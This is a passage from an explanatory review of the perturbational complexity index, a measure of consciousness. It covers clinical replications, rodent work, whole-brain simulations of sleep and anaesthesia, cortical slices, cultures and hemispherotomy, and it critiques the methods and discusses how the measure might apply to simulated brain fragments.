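Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, applied the same cutoff to 24 new patients in Moscow. The people who computed PCI did not know the diagnoses. Eleven of the twelve minimally conscious patients scored above 0.31, as did one patient who had already emerged from that state and four of the eleven clinically unresponsive patients. The two minimally conscious patients with the most abnormal resting brain activity also scored high, so the response to the pulse again provided information that the spontaneous recording did not.

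A patient's result is the highest score from any stimulated site, so testing fewer sites lowers the chance of finding a high score. The Moscow team could stimulate only one site in half its patients, because of injuries or fatigue, whereas Casarotto and colleagues had stimulated three or more in about 71% of theirs. Some of the Moscow values may therefore be too low.

Sinitsyn and colleagues had six-month outcomes for seven patients, all of whom had high PCI scores. The four who had been minimally conscious could all communicate again. Of the three who had been unresponsive, one had become minimally conscious and two had not improved. Seven patients are too few to show that a high PCI predicts recovery, and there were no low-scoring patients for comparison.

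The replication followed the original method closely, with the same make of equipment and the same processing, and two of its authors had also worked on the 2016 study. It therefore gives good reason to expect the cutoff to work in another hospital that uses the same method, but no reason to expect it to work if the method changes. The method includes filtering out everything above 45 Hz, sampling 362.5 times a second and counting only from 8 to 300 milliseconds after the pulse. A simulation team can copy most of these steps.

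Sinitsyn and colleagues set PCI to zero when the source entropy was 0.08 or less, which corresponds to about 1% of the matrix entries being ones. This minimum is worth copying in any case, but the zero only means "no response" and should be left out of any average.

PCI remains a specialist's test. By 2020 it had entered guidelines for diagnosing disorders of consciousness, but Sinitsyn and colleagues describe the guidelines as giving it fairly modest weight in telling minimally conscious from unresponsive patients. Repeated bedside examination was still the standard, and the Moscow neurologists examined each patient five times over two or three days. Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, give recommendations for using TMS with scalp recording in clinics. Few wards do this casually because, by their account, it requires an amplifier that can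 cope with the magnetic pulse and preferably a navigation system that tracks the coil against a scan of the patient's brain. Twitching scalp muscles can still spoil the recording. A simulation avoids these practical difficulties, but its PCI value would still be hard to interpret.

### What people's reports can anchor

The scale depends on people's reports of what they experienced. Awake volunteers can report immediately, and dreamers can report a few minutes later. If a patient can't report anything but their brain responds in the same way, researchers assume the patient is probably in the same condition as the people who could. This inference is reasonable from one human brain to another.

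Reports support the high scores better than the low ones. Somebody who describes a dream almost certainly had one, but a person who describes nothing may have had an experience and forgotten it. The problem is clearest with midazolam, which doctors use partly because patients remember so little afterwards. If some of the sedated volunteers had experiences, some of the "unconscious" scores in the calibration came from conscious people.

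This weakens the case for treating a low score in a fragment as more informative than a high one. Low scores in people are supposed to be evidence that consciousness needs both integration and differentiation, but they support that hypothesis only to the extent that we can trust people to remember any experiences they had.

### Rats and mice

The clinical method stimulates too large an area to be used on a mouse. According to Ziemann and colleagues, the field of a typical figure-of-eight coil spreads over 8 to 12 square centimetres, which is more cortex than a mouse has. To measure perturbational complexity in rodents, researchers therefore send a small electric current through an electrode implanted in the cortex and record the response from other electrodes on or in the animal's head.

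The rodent researchers also switched to PCI-ST, which works directly on recordings like theirs. According to the 2024 review *Utilization of Single-Pulse Transcranial-Evoked Potentials in Neurological and Psychiatric Clinical Practice*, PCI-ST seems to perform about as well as the original in patients. The researchers had no human cutoff to apply, so they compared each animal with itself in different states. Mice averaged 45.5 awake and 16.5 under isoflurane, an anaesthetic gas. Deep sleep and anaesthesia also lowered PCI-ST in rats.

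The mouse values depend on the settings used, so their closeness to the human averages for PCI-ST doesn't show that mice and people share a common scale. The finding is that the values fell within the same animals, which holds because the researchers kept everything else the same.

Comparing mice awake and under isoflurane shows that the index follows the state of a rodent's brain. Mice cannot report whether they were conscious, so treating the index as a measure of their consciousness also requires assuming that anaesthesia does to their experience what it does to ours. Most people find this easy to accept because the brains and the effects of the drugs are so similar. A team can also compare a simulated fragment with itself, for instance before and after changing a setting, but no one knows of a setting at which the fragment is conscious or has lost consciousness, so the comparison has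 no equivalent of isoflurane.

### Silence after the pulse

Rosanova and colleagues investigated why so many unresponsive patients have low scores even though large parts of their cortex are intact and active. They compared 16 such patients, all with low PCI, with 20 healthy people awake, eight of whom they also recorded asleep. In the patients, the pulse set off a strong burst of activity, and after about a tenth of a second, the fast activity above 20 Hz dropped below its normal level. In scalp recordings, this drop is the usual sign that neurons have stopped firing, a silence called an OFF-period. The sleepers also had OFF-periods, but none of the healthy people had them while awake.

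It probably happens this way. When a neuron fires, potassium leaves the cell through channels that open with activity, which makes the neuron harder to excite. In a waking brain, chemical signals from the brainstem keep this effect small. In deep sleep those signals weaken, the effect grows, and a neuron that has just responded to an input falls silent for up to a few hundred milliseconds. Strong inhibition from other neurons can also silence it. While the neuron is silent, it doesn't excite its neighbours, so the chain of effects that began with the pulse breaks off. When it starts firing again, its activity depends little on the pulse.

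Rosanova and colleagues tracked this break in the recordings by measuring phase-locking, which is high when the waves after each pulse rise and fall at the same moments from one repetition to the next. While phase-locking lasts, the pulse is still controlling the activity. After a pulse to the parietal cortex, near the top of the head, it lasted about 248 milliseconds in awake people, but only 168 in sleeping people and 167 in patients. PCI also stopped growing sooner in the patients, at about 197 milliseconds, compared with 272 in the awake volunteers.

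The drugs also fit this account. Sarasso and colleagues propose that propofol strengthens inhibition, so the response dies out close to where it began. They think xenon acts on potassium channels and lets a single wave of silence spread across much of the cortex. The response is poorly integrated under propofol and poorly differentiated under xenon, but silence may cause both. Ketamine produces neither effect to the same degree, which may be why the response stays complex.

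Most of the evidence for the mechanism is correlational. Patients whose silence came earlier tended to have a PCI that stopped growing earlier, with the timing of the silence accounting for a little under half of the variation. In one patient followed from unresponsiveness to recovery, the silence faded while PCI climbed to waking levels. But the researchers had chosen only patients with low scores, so the study can't show whether the silence is missing in unresponsive patients who score high. They also inferred the silence from scalp recordings, without recording single neurons. A simulation would be a good way to test the mechanism, because a team can see every spike and turn down the potassium current to find out whether PCI rises.

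If the mechanism is right, a circuit with all its connections intact can have a low PCI because of a temporary state. A fragment in a slow-wave regime, in which firing and silence alternate as they do in deep sleep, might score low even if its parts are richly connected. Adjusting one parameter could then raise its score sharply, even with no new parts added. Since most present models leave out the brainstem's chemical signals, a team that gets a low score should check the response for a silent period before concluding that the fragment is poorly integrated.

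## Running the measures on simulated whole brains

Several groups have computed PCI on simulations of the whole human brain, mostly to find out why the index falls in sleep and under anaesthesia. These simulations are far too coarse to count as emulations, since each one models the brain as a few dozen regions with a handful of equations per region. They are still useful to a team with a simulated fragment, because their builders can change one setting at a time and see how the score changes.

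### From a wiring map to a simulated brain

The builders start by dividing the brain, or just the cortex, into regions, usually between 68 and 90. To find out which regions are connected, they use diffusion imaging, a form of MRI that traces bundles of nerve fibres in a living person. It gives a rough strength and length for the connection between each pair of regions, and the resulting table is called a connectome. Diffusion imaging doesn't show which way a fibre carries signals, so most of these connectomes give each connection the same strength in both directions.

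Each region then gets a neural mass model, a set of equations for the average activity of a whole population of neurons. Goldman, Kusch and colleagues (2023), in *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics*, give each of 68 cortical regions an excitatory population and an inhibitory one. In its simplest form, the equation for a population's firing rate, ν, is

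T × dν/dt = F(input) − ν

F is the rate at which neurons of that type would fire given their current input, and T sets how quickly the population approaches that rate. The researchers fit F to simulations of single neurons. They also compared the equations with a network of 10,000 individually simulated neurons, and the two behaved similarly.

Finally, the builders join the regions. Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025), in *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, use the same kind of model and write the excitatory input to region k as

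input to k = ν_k(t) + background drive + noise + G × Σ_j C_jk × ν_j(t − d_jk / v)

C_jk is the strength of the connection from region j to region k, d_jk is the distance between them and v is the speed of the signal. Each region therefore receives its neighbours' activity with a delay. If signals travel at 4 metres per second, for example, activity from a region 10 centimetres away arrives after 25 milliseconds. Long-range connections are all excitatory, and inhibition stays within a region.

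The global coupling, G, multiplies every long-range connection by the same amount. When G is zero, the regions are independent, and they affect one another more as G increases. Raising G is the closest these models come to joining fragments together, although it strengthens every connection at once.

Most of the groups use a free simulator, The Virtual Brain. Goldman and colleagues have made their code public, and a model of this size runs on an ordinary workstation, so a team could practise on one before trying the measures on its own fragment. However, each unit in these models is a whole cortical area, so PCI captures variety between areas but not within them. A simulated column or slice would be smaller than one unit.

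### Choices that the user has to make

Clinicians all follow roughly the same procedure for PCI, but modellers' procedures vary, and their choices affect what the resulting number means. Two further studies show how wide the range is. Gaglioti, Nieus and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Local Manipulations on Spontaneous and Evoked Brain Complexity*, silenced parts of a model and measured the effect. Stikvoort, Pérez-Ordoyo and colleagues (2025), in *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity*, fitted a separate model to each of their patients and volunteers.

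| Study | Regions | Perturbation | Runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman and colleagues | 68 | 50 ms of extra input to one region, in three sizes | 40 per setting | Lempel-Ziv count divided by H |
| Sacha and colleagues | 68 | 50 ms of extra input to one region, in one size | 60 per condition | Lempel-Ziv count divided by H |
| Breyton and colleagues | 84 | Brief current into one of 17 regions | 140 or 6 per region | PCI formula, divided by its value without the pulse |
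| Gaglioti and colleagues | 76 | 5 ms of extra input to one of 12 regions | 500 per region | PCI |
| Stikvoort and colleagues | 90 | One region at a time pushed into oscillation | 1 or 100 per region | A version of PCI-ST |

The site of the pulse is the easiest choice to vary. Goldman and colleagues stimulated only the right premotor cortex, at the front of the brain, as did Sacha and colleagues, so both sets of results might depend on that region's connections. Stikvoort and colleagues stimulated all 90 regions in turn, which no clinician could do, and found the same trend at every site. A team with a small fragment can probably stimulate every unit, or at least a large random sample.

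It makes sense to measure the size of the pulse against the background noise. Goldman and colleagues used pulses that added 0.01, 0.1 or 1 Hz to the input rate, where the noise was about 0.1 Hz. PCI separated wake-like from sleep-like settings at all three sizes, most clearly for the weaker pulses.

That last result is a little suspicious. Clinicians binarise an average of many responses, but Goldman and colleagues, and later Sacha and colleagues, binarised each run separately. When a pulse is a tenth the size of the noise, most of the 1s in a single run are probably unrelated to the pulse, so the score may partly reflect the model's spontaneous activity. Scoring runs with no pulse in the same way would show how much.

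The threshold raises the same issue. Goldman and colleagues shuffled the activity from before the pulse 500 times and set the threshold from the largest values in the shuffled data, which is close to the clinical method. Breyton and colleagues instead used a fixed firing rate that they picked by eye. This works in their model because each region is nearly always either clearly active or clearly quiet. But a region that was active anyway gets a one whether or not the pulse reached it. To correct for this, they repeat each run with the same random noise but no pulse, and divide one score by the other. In their reply to a reviewer, they acknowledge that they had to adapt PCI to simulated data.

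All of these groups except Stikvoort and colleagues recorded firing rates. Scalp electrodes mostly pick up the currents that neurons receive, and a region can receive plenty of input without firing. A simulated matrix of firing rates might therefore contain zeros where a clinical recording would have ones. A team that wants to compare its results with clinical ones should record input currents, but a team that only wants to compare its own assembly stages can use either signal, as long as it uses the same one at every stage.

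The time window varies more than anything else. Goldman and colleagues and Sacha and colleagues analysed the first 300 milliseconds after the pulse, as clinicians do. Breyton and colleagues analysed ten seconds, much longer than the response lasts in a real brain. They call this a major limitation, although they argue that their equations have no fixed timescale, so ten simulated seconds needn't correspond to ten real ones. Stikvoort and colleagues fitted their models to slow changes in blood oxygen, filtered to between 0.04 and 0.07 Hz. A single cycle at those frequencies takes 14 to 25 seconds, so their models' response to a perturbation isn't the fast electrical response that PCI measures in people.

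The number of runs matters most when a group keeps only the highest score. Breyton and colleagues ran 140 trials for each of 17 regions in the range of settings that interested them most, and six trials per region elsewhere. They therefore took the highest of 2,380 scores in one part of the map and the highest of 102 in the rest. If the scores had the same bell-shaped distribution everywhere, the first maximum would lie about 3.5 standard deviations above the average and the second about 2.5. The difference in the number of trials may therefore explain some of the peak they report. Using the same number everywhere would have avoided the problem but required more computing.

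### Simulated sleep and anaesthesia

PCI seems to be low in unresponsive patients because neurons fall silent after the pulse, probably in part because of potassium currents. Goldman and colleagues tested a very similar explanation, though they set out to model ordinary sleep. In their model, each spike of an excitatory neuron adds a fixed amount, b, to an adaptation current, which opposes further firing and decays with a time constant of half a second. At a steady five spikes per second, a b of 60 picoamperes (pA) builds up to 150 pA of opposing current. In a waking brain, chemicals such as acetylcholine keep b low.

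With b at zero, the regions fire irregularly and out of step, and their activity has a peak near 10 Hz, as in a person resting with their eyes closed. With b at 60 pA, the whole model switches to slow waves. Each population can either fire steadily or stay almost silent. Firing builds up adaptation until the population goes quiet, and it stays quiet until the adaptation has worn off and noise can start it firing again.

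Goldman and colleagues measured PCI at b values of 0, 20, 40 and 60 pA. It was still high at 40 pA and much lower at 60 pA. The scores in the slow-wave regime also varied more from run to run, perhaps because the response depends heavily on whether the pulse arrives while the neurons are firing or silent. A pulse in the wake-like regime caused weaker but longer-lasting effects that reached more regions. In the slow-wave regime, it caused a large response that stayed near the stimulated region.

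The researchers changed no connections, so the low scores came from the change of state alone. A team whose fragment scores low can reduce the adaptation current, or its equivalent in their model, and measure again. The sudden drop suggests that testing only a few widely spaced values could miss the transition.

The switch to slow waves occurs under many settings. Goldman and colleagues simulated 675,840 combinations for seven seconds each, and strong adaptation produced slow waves across the range of coupling strengths and timescales they tried. They identified slow waves by how much the firing rates fluctuated, so the scan supports the switch between regimes but not necessarily the drop in PCI at every combination. In models built from two different people's connectomes, the switch happened at somewhat different settings.

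Sacha and colleagues extended the approach to anaesthetics by changing how long signals last at the synapses, the junctions between neurons. Propofol prolongs inhibition, so they lengthened the decay time of inhibitory signals from 5 to 7 milliseconds. Ketamine and xenon block NMDA receptors, which carry part of the excitatory signal, so the researchers shortened the decay time of excitatory signals from 5 to 3.75 milliseconds. For sleep, they kept both decay times at 5 milliseconds and raised b from 5 to 120 pA.

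These small changes are enough because the active state is fragile. In the equations for a single region, a population with an inhibitory decay of 5 milliseconds and a b of 5 pA can keep firing without outside input. At 7 milliseconds, silence is the only stable state. Longer inhibition and shorter excitation both reduce how much adaptation the active state can survive, so a change at the synapse and a change in adaptation can produce similar slow waves.

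In 60 runs per condition, simulated sleep and the two simulated anaesthetics gave lower PCI than simulated wakefulness. The anaesthetics did not differ significantly, and both gave slightly lower PCI than sleep. In the wake-like runs, the pulse's effects spread across much of the cortex, and some regions responded late. In the other conditions, only a few regions responded, mostly soon after the pulse.

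The anaesthetic conditions also had more adaptation than wakefulness, with b at 30 pA instead of 5, which somewhat complicates the comparison. Goldman and colleagues found high scores at 20 and 40 pA, so the extra adaptation alone probably wouldn't have lowered PCI this much, but the two models differ in other settings too. Sacha and colleagues also set b to 120 pA for the sleep condition, and Goldman and colleagues caution that these population equations become inaccurate above about 100 pA.

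Ketamine is a worse problem, because people under ketamine keep a high PCI while people under xenon have a low one. The model uses a single setting for both drugs, so it can't reproduce both results, and its low PCI matches only xenon. Yet when Sacha and colleagues measured how closely activity follows the wiring, the same setting matched brain scans of people under ketamine.

The model leaves out ketamine's effects other than shortening excitatory signals, which is a reasonable simplification for a first attempt. But it means that a simulation can reproduce a drug's best-known molecular effect and still give the wrong PCI. Realistic synapses don't guarantee that a fragment will have the PCI of a living brain in the same state.

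### Coupling that is too weak or too strong

Breyton and colleagues simulated 84 brain regions, including some below the cortex, wired according to one healthy person's connectome. They varied the coupling between regions and the amount of noise. With weak coupling, the regions mostly act alone, and a pulse to one of them hardly affects the rest. With strong coupling, most regions drive one another so hard that they stay active all the time, and a pulse can't move them out of that state. At intermediate coupling, with G at about 0.55, groups of regions switch on together in cascades of many sizes.

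A pulse made the most difference at that intermediate setting. The best pulse raised the complexity of the next ten seconds to about five times its value in the same run without a pulse. Away from this setting, the ratio stayed close to 1. The unequal number of trials may have exaggerated the peak but probably didn't create it, because fluidity, a measure that uses neither pulses nor maximum scores, peaked near the same coupling. Fluidity is how much the pattern of correlations between regions changes over time.

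Some pulses at the intermediate setting instead lowered complexity by breaking up a cascade already under way. Keeping only the highest score hides this. It would be better to report the whole spread of scores, because a fragment in which pulses can either raise or lower complexity is in a different condition from one in which they have no effect.

A fivefold rise is also a poor measure of how complex the response was, because a score can rise fivefold from 0.02 to 0.10 or from 0.10 to 0.50. The ratio measures how much difference the pulse makes, which is worth knowing, but it can't be compared with the clinical threshold or another model's score.

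For a team that is joining fragments, the shape of the curve matters more than its height. The score rises with coupling and then falls, even though the regions affect one another more strongly past the peak. This fits the hypothesis behind PCI. A fall in the score after the team joins two fragments could therefore mean either that the new connections are too weak to matter or that they are so strong that they lock the activity of the whole system together. The team could tell which by scaling the new connections up and down by a common factor, as G does.

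Spontaneous Lempel-Ziv complexity wouldn't have revealed the second problem. It jumped at about the same coupling and stayed high as the coupling got stronger, even though pulses no longer had much effect. The two measures differ partly because of how Breyton and colleagues define them. Their evoked score divides by the complexity of the run without a pulse, so it can stay near 1 however complex the activity is. Their spontaneous score is a raw count with no correction for the share of ones.

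They then looked for the same regimes in spontaneous scalp recordings from 15 of the volunteers whom Sarasso and colleagues had anaesthetised with propofol, xenon or ketamine, five per drug. They compared each person's recordings awake and under anaesthesia. They reasoned that if the intermediate regime accompanies consciousness, fluidity should fall under propofol and xenon.

Fluidity, like PCI, separated the recordings that went with reports of experience from those that didn't, with no errors. Spontaneous Lempel-Ziv complexity was less reliable. It clearly fell in all five people under propofol, but in only three of the five under xenon, where the other two had overlapping values. Under ketamine, it rose in two people, fell in two and showed no clear difference in one. A fourth measure, the number of distinct patterns in a recording, fell in every person under every drug. Because it fell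 even in the people on ketamine, who were dreaming, it is a good detector of anaesthesia but a poor detector of experience.

This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. The researchers tried four measures on 30 recordings and found one that separated them perfectly, which would be more impressive if they had named that measure in advance and then tested it on new people. They also didn't fit the model to any of the volunteers. They used the model to decide which features of a recording to look at, and the test supports that choice. The test doesn't show that a simulated brain with a given score is in the same condition as a person with that score.

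### Silencing parts of the brain

Gaglioti and colleagues took a working model and switched parts of it off, roughly the reverse of assembling one. Their wiring map has 76 areas and draws on tracing studies, in which researchers inject a dye-like substance into an animal's brain and follow where it goes. Unlike diffusion imaging, tracing shows the direction of each connection. The drawback is that the anatomy comes largely from macaque monkeys.

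The researchers silenced twenty groups of three areas, all in the right hemisphere, by removing their background excitation and increasing their inhibition until they stopped firing. One group consisted of the first two visual areas and a neighbouring area, and another of areas that handle touch and movement. Each time, about 4% of the model fell silent. The researchers then stimulated areas in the same hemisphere, 500 times per area, and compared the responses with those of the intact model. To measure spontaneous complexity, they simulated 4,000 seconds per condition.

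PCI dropped in all twenty cases, but spontaneous Lempel-Ziv complexity didn't follow the same systematic pattern. The size of the drop in PCI depended on which areas the researchers had silenced, and well-connected areas towards the back of the brain mattered most for complexity. Some neuroscientists think this part of the cortex matters most for consciousness, but a model that uses the same kind of equations for every area can only reflect where the connections are.

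This is probably the most useful of these studies for a team that builds in stages. The presence or absence of pieces covering 4% of the model made a consistent difference to PCI, so the index can be sensitive to fairly small changes. The result also supports sending in pulses instead of only observing the model's ongoing activity, because losing a few regions removes paths along which a disturbance could spread, even if the remaining regions stay as active and varied as before.

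Gaglioti and colleagues tuned the intact model to the coupling at which a pulse produced the largest response. Almost any change to a system at its best setting makes it worse, so silencing may have lowered PCI partly by moving the model off that setting. It would be worth readjusting the coupling after each silencing to see how much PCI recovers.

The other reason is that silenced areas left in the matrix as empty rows lower the score even when the remaining areas respond exactly as before. With three empty rows out of 76, the effect is no more than about 4% as long as ones make up at most half of the remaining entries. The effect would be larger if a team silenced half its fragment, and the team should then leave the silent units out of both matrices.

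A team that knows its model's wiring could also shuffle the connection strengths, keeping the same set of strengths but assigning them to different pairs of regions. Goldman and colleagues did this in their model to study spontaneous activity, and the peak in coordination between regions about 65 millimetres apart, a sign of travelling waves, disappeared. Applying a pulse after the same shuffle and measuring PCI would show whether a high value depends on the particular wiring or whether any wiring of the same overall strength would produce it.

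### Models fitted to patients and sleepers

The models so far are generic, but Stikvoort and colleagues built one for each person from a brain scan and tested whether the models of unconscious people were less complex. They used scans of 13 healthy people, 11 minimally conscious patients and 10 patients in an unresponsive (vegetative) state, plus scans of another 18 healthy people both awake and in deep sleep.

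The researchers modeled each of 90 brain regions as an oscillator that would settle down without noise. To build each person's model, they started from an average wiring map of healthy people and adjusted each connection until the model reproduced how activity in one region predicted activity in another a little later in that person's scan. They adjusted the two directions of a connection separately, so region A could affect region B more than B affected A. To perturb the model, they pushed one region past the point at which it starts to oscillate by itself.

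The scores fell in the expected order.

| Group | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls | 130 | 28 |
| Minimally conscious | 122 | 27 |
| Unresponsive | 116 | 22 |
| Sleep study, awake | 173 | 41 |
| Sleep study, deep sleep | 131 | 33 |

The differences between the patient groups are small. Cohen's d, which measures a difference in standard deviations, is 0.31 between the healthy and the minimally conscious, 0.25 between the minimally conscious and the unresponsive, and 0.57 between the healthy and the unresponsive. If the scores follow bell curves, a random score from a healthy person's model would be higher than one from an unresponsive patient's model about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Between wakefulness and deep sleep, d is 1.13, so a random waking score would be higher about 79% of the time. Clinical PCI separates such groups almost completely.

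All of these differences are statistically significant, but their significance may be overstated. Stikvoort and colleagues count each region's score separately, so their comparison of controls and patients rests on 3,060 scores from 34 people, and the 90 scores from each person's model are not independent. The fitting procedure may also have exaggerated the differences. The researchers first fitted a model to each group's average, then used it as the starting point for the model of each person in that group. If the fitting stopped before it had fully removed the effect of the starting point, members of a group would look more alike than they are, and the groups would look more different.

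The models of conscious people also had more lopsided connections, with one direction much stronger than the other. Lopsidedness makes activity irreversible, meaning a recording of it looks different when played backwards. Both properties were associated with higher scores. Stikvoort and colleagues suggest that if the resting brain already determines the response to a pulse, clinicians might not need the pulse.

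Their own figures only weakly support this for patients. The correlation between irreversibility and the simulated score was only 0.39 among the patients and their controls, compared with 0.69 in the sleep study, where the groups are easy to tell apart anyway. Gaglioti and colleagues found that pulses revealed damage that spontaneous complexity did not, and the Moscow patients are another reason to keep the pulse. Stikvoort and colleagues don't claim to have settled the question, since they never compared a simulated score with the same person's clinical PCI.

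### Comparing the scores

Volunteers in the sleep study averaged 173 awake and 131 in deep sleep. Healthy controls in the patient study averaged only 130, although they were awake. The models had the same number of regions and the same equations, and the same researchers calculated both sets of scores. But the scans came from different machines with different settings, which seems to have shifted the scores by about as much as falling asleep does. A cutoff halfway between the sleep study's two averages would classify the average healthy control as asleep.

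If scores can't be compared between two datasets in one paper, they can't be compared between papers either. Goldman and colleagues and Sacha and colleagues divide the Lempel-Ziv count by H but omit the clinical formula's correction for length. At one sample per millisecond, a 300-millisecond response from 68 regions would have 20,400 entries, and their score would be about 1,425 times the clinical one. Comparisons within each study are unaffected because all its matrices are the same size, but the scores can't be compared with 0.31. Breyton and colleagues report a ratio, where 1 means that the pulse made no difference. The version of PCI-ST that Stikvoort and colleagues use has no fixed maximum.

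Within each model, though, the results agree well. Models using three quite different sets of equations scored lower when researchers put them into a slow-wave state, weakened their coupling or made it too strong, or silenced some of their regions. Models fitted to unconscious people also scored lower on average than those fitted to conscious people scanned on the same machine. Because the results are so consistent, the measures are probably not reflecting a quirk of one simulator or formula. They can distinguish regimes within a single model if everything else stays the same.

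The very small p-values in some of these papers are weaker evidence than they appear. Sacha and colleagues report one below 10⁻²⁷ for the difference between wakefulness and simulated propofol, but their 60 runs differ only in the random noise. A group can make the p-value as small as it likes by running the model more times. The result shows only that the difference isn't due to noise in that model, with that connectome and those settings. To test whether the difference is general, a team would have to vary the settings and the wiring too, and treat each new version of the model as one observation.

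These groups all kept the number of regions fixed and changed how the regions behaved. None of them measured PCI while adding regions step by step. A team that assembles a brain changes both the number of regions and their behavior, and each new piece can also shift the rest of the model into a different regime. To separate the two effects, the team could measure PCI at each stage of assembly under several levels of coupling and adaptation, then compare the stages' highest scores instead of their scores at one arbitrary setting.

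## Running the measures on isolated tissue and on simulations of single circuits

A simulated brain fragment consists of neurons, whereas each node in a whole-brain model stands for an entire cortical area. The fragment's closest living equivalent is a slice of cortex kept alive in a dish. The slice retains much of its local wiring but has lost contact with the rest of the brain, and hardly anybody thinks it is conscious. Researchers have computed versions of PCI on slices and on cultured neurons, and their results show how the index behaves in a small circuit.

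### Slices of ferret cortex

For *Bistability, Causality, and Complexity in Cortical Networks* (2017), D'Andola, Rebollo and colleagues cut slices 0.4 millimetres thick from the visual cortex of ferrets and laid 16 electrodes over an area of about 3 by 0.9 millimetres. They sent a very brief current into the deep layers about every ten seconds until they had 15 responses. They used the high-frequency part of each electrode's signal to estimate how much the nearby neurons were firing.

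Because they used firing, they could skip source estimation. They compared each electrode's average firing after the pulse with its own activity before it, and entered a one wherever firing was significantly higher or lower. Counting only increases would miss the neurons that a pulse silences. The rest of the calculation followed Casali, except that it covered two seconds of response.

Without drugs, a slice produces slow waves, with about 0.3 seconds of firing followed by nearly five seconds of silence. A pulse triggers another burst and another silence. D'Andola and colleagues then added norepinephrine and carbachol, a drug that imitates acetylcholine, to mimic the arousal signals of a waking brain. These chemicals work largely by blocking potassium currents. The researchers gave other slices kainate, which simply makes neurons more excitable. The table shows firing and irregularity relative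 to the slow-wave condition.

| Condition | Slices | Firing rate | Irregularity of ongoing activity | PCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow waves, no drug | 29 | 1 | 1 | 0.103 |
| Norepinephrine and carbachol | 14 | 1.48 | 1.39 | 0.184 |
| Kainate | 15 | 2.56 | 1.71 | 0.117 |

Kainate raised firing and irregularity the most, so the kainate slices would have looked the most complex from their ongoing activity alone, yet PCI stayed close to its slow-wave value. After each pulse, the neurons in kainate soon started firing again, but at different moments each time. With the arousal chemicals, waves of activity came back at the same delays for up to two seconds. The statistical step in PCI removes activity that doesn't repeat from pulse to pulse, so only the repeating waves raised the score.

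Excitability does have some effect. In slices from three other cortical areas, kainate raised PCI, but by less than the arousal chemicals did.

All of these scores are far below 0.31. Even the awake-like slices would fall at the bottom of the range for people in deep sleep. Smoothing probably explains part of the gap, because D'Andola and colleagues averaged the firing over 80 milliseconds but sampled it every 5 milliseconds, so each column of the matrix nearly repeats the one before. Destexhe and colleagues warn that versions of PCI adapted to other kinds of recording "cannot infer consciousness directly". The slices do show that the index can track a change of state in a piece of tissue a few millimetres across.

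*Impact of GABAA and GABAB Inhibition on Cortical Dynamics and Perturbational Complexity* (Barbero-Castillo, Mateos-Aparicio and colleagues, 2021), a later study from the same laboratory, found almost the same slow-wave average, 0.10, in 58 slices. Individual slices ranged from 0.07 to 0.14. To get closer to wakefulness, the researchers added the arousal chemicals, cooled the slices by two degrees and lowered the calcium around them. In 20 slices measured in both states, the average rose from 0.103 to 0.141. A slice that scores 0.14 could therefore be in either state, and only a comparison with its own earlier score would show which.

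The researchers also found that changing the strength of the pulse between 50 and 300 microamperes made no significant difference, but changing the number of pulses did. The average was 0.092 with 15 pulses and between 0.083 and 0.085 with 30, 60 or 100, probably because averaging over too few pulses leaves more ones in the matrix by chance. They settled on 40 pulses.

Their main experiment weakened inhibition step by step. Blocking fast inhibition lowered PCI in both states, and at the highest dose the awake-like slices scored lower than they had during slow waves. Blocking slow inhibition clearly lowered PCI only during slow waves. Without inhibition, the neurons excite one another into short bursts that look alike every time, and eventually into something close to a seizure. A team that joins fragments with excitatory connections alone shifts the balance towards excitation with each join,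 which could itself lower PCI.

### Neurons without their original wiring

*Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* (Colombi, Nieus and colleagues, 2021) tested cultures that lack the cortical layers and columns preserved in a slice. The researchers separated the cortex of rat embryos into single cells and let the cells grow new connections on a plate with 60 electrodes. After five to seven weeks, the cultures fired in synchronised bursts, a little like slow waves. The researchers gave each of nine cultures 120 pulses at each of two sites, added carbachol, and repeated the pulses an hour later.

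They also measured the ongoing activity with an index called neural complexity. To calculate it, they divided the electrodes into two groups and computed the mutual information between the groups' firing rates, which is how much knowing one group's rate reduces uncertainty about the other's. They repeated this for many divisions of several sizes, averaged the results for each size, and added up the averages.

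Carbachol broke up the bursts and raised neural complexity by about 130%, but PCI rose by only 22%. Much of that rise came from one culture, where the source entropy, H, had dropped sharply while the response looked no richer than before. Dividing by a small H inflates the score, so Colombi and colleagues treated this culture as an outlier. Without it, the rise was 11% and no longer statistically significant. The inflated score is a sound reason for the exclusion, although dropping data after seeing the results is usually bad practice. PCI computed from the slower electrical signals instead of spikes barely changed, from 0.207 to 0.214.

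Colombi and colleagues contrast the 22% with a rise of about 80% in slices and 100% in people going from deep sleep to waking. They suggest that arousal chemicals can't produce complex responses unless the network has a suitable architecture, with strong local links and feedback loops.

That seems plausible, but the experiments differ in other ways. The cultures received carbachol without norepinephrine, at 40 times the concentration used in the slices. The analysis covered only half a second after the pulse, whereas PCI in the awake-like slices kept growing for two seconds. In the second slice study, the rise was only about 37%. The cultures probably do respond less than slices, but how much less is uncertain.

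The jump in neural complexity is also hard to interpret. Colombi and colleagues suspect that individual neurons became noisier, but independent noise doesn't create mutual information, apart from estimation errors. Another possibility is that when a culture is mostly silent between bursts, its two halves have little variation to share, and carbachol spread the activity out. On either explanation, the ongoing activity changed a great deal while the effects of a pulse barely changed.

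A simulation team can run a better-controlled version of this experiment by shuffling which neurons connect to which while keeping the chemistry, the pulse and the analysis the same.

### Cortex cut off inside an awake person

Surgeons isolate a much larger piece of human cortex in a hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy. They cut the connections between the diseased cortex and the rest of the brain but leave the tissue in place with its blood supply. The patient wakes up, recovers and talks. Nobody can question the isolated cortex, because it has no pathway to speech or movement.

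In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025), Colombo, Favaro and colleagues compared scalp recordings of ten young patients before and after surgery that disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large part of one in the other three. All were awake during the recordings, and the researchers excluded stretches with epileptic discharges.

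After surgery, the isolated cortex produced strong slow waves, below 2 Hz, that were still there years later. Its spectral exponent, which describes how steeply the signal's power falls from slow to fast frequencies, reached values typical of deep anaesthesia and the vegetative state. Compared with recordings from other children, the connected side looked awake and the isolated side looked deeply asleep.

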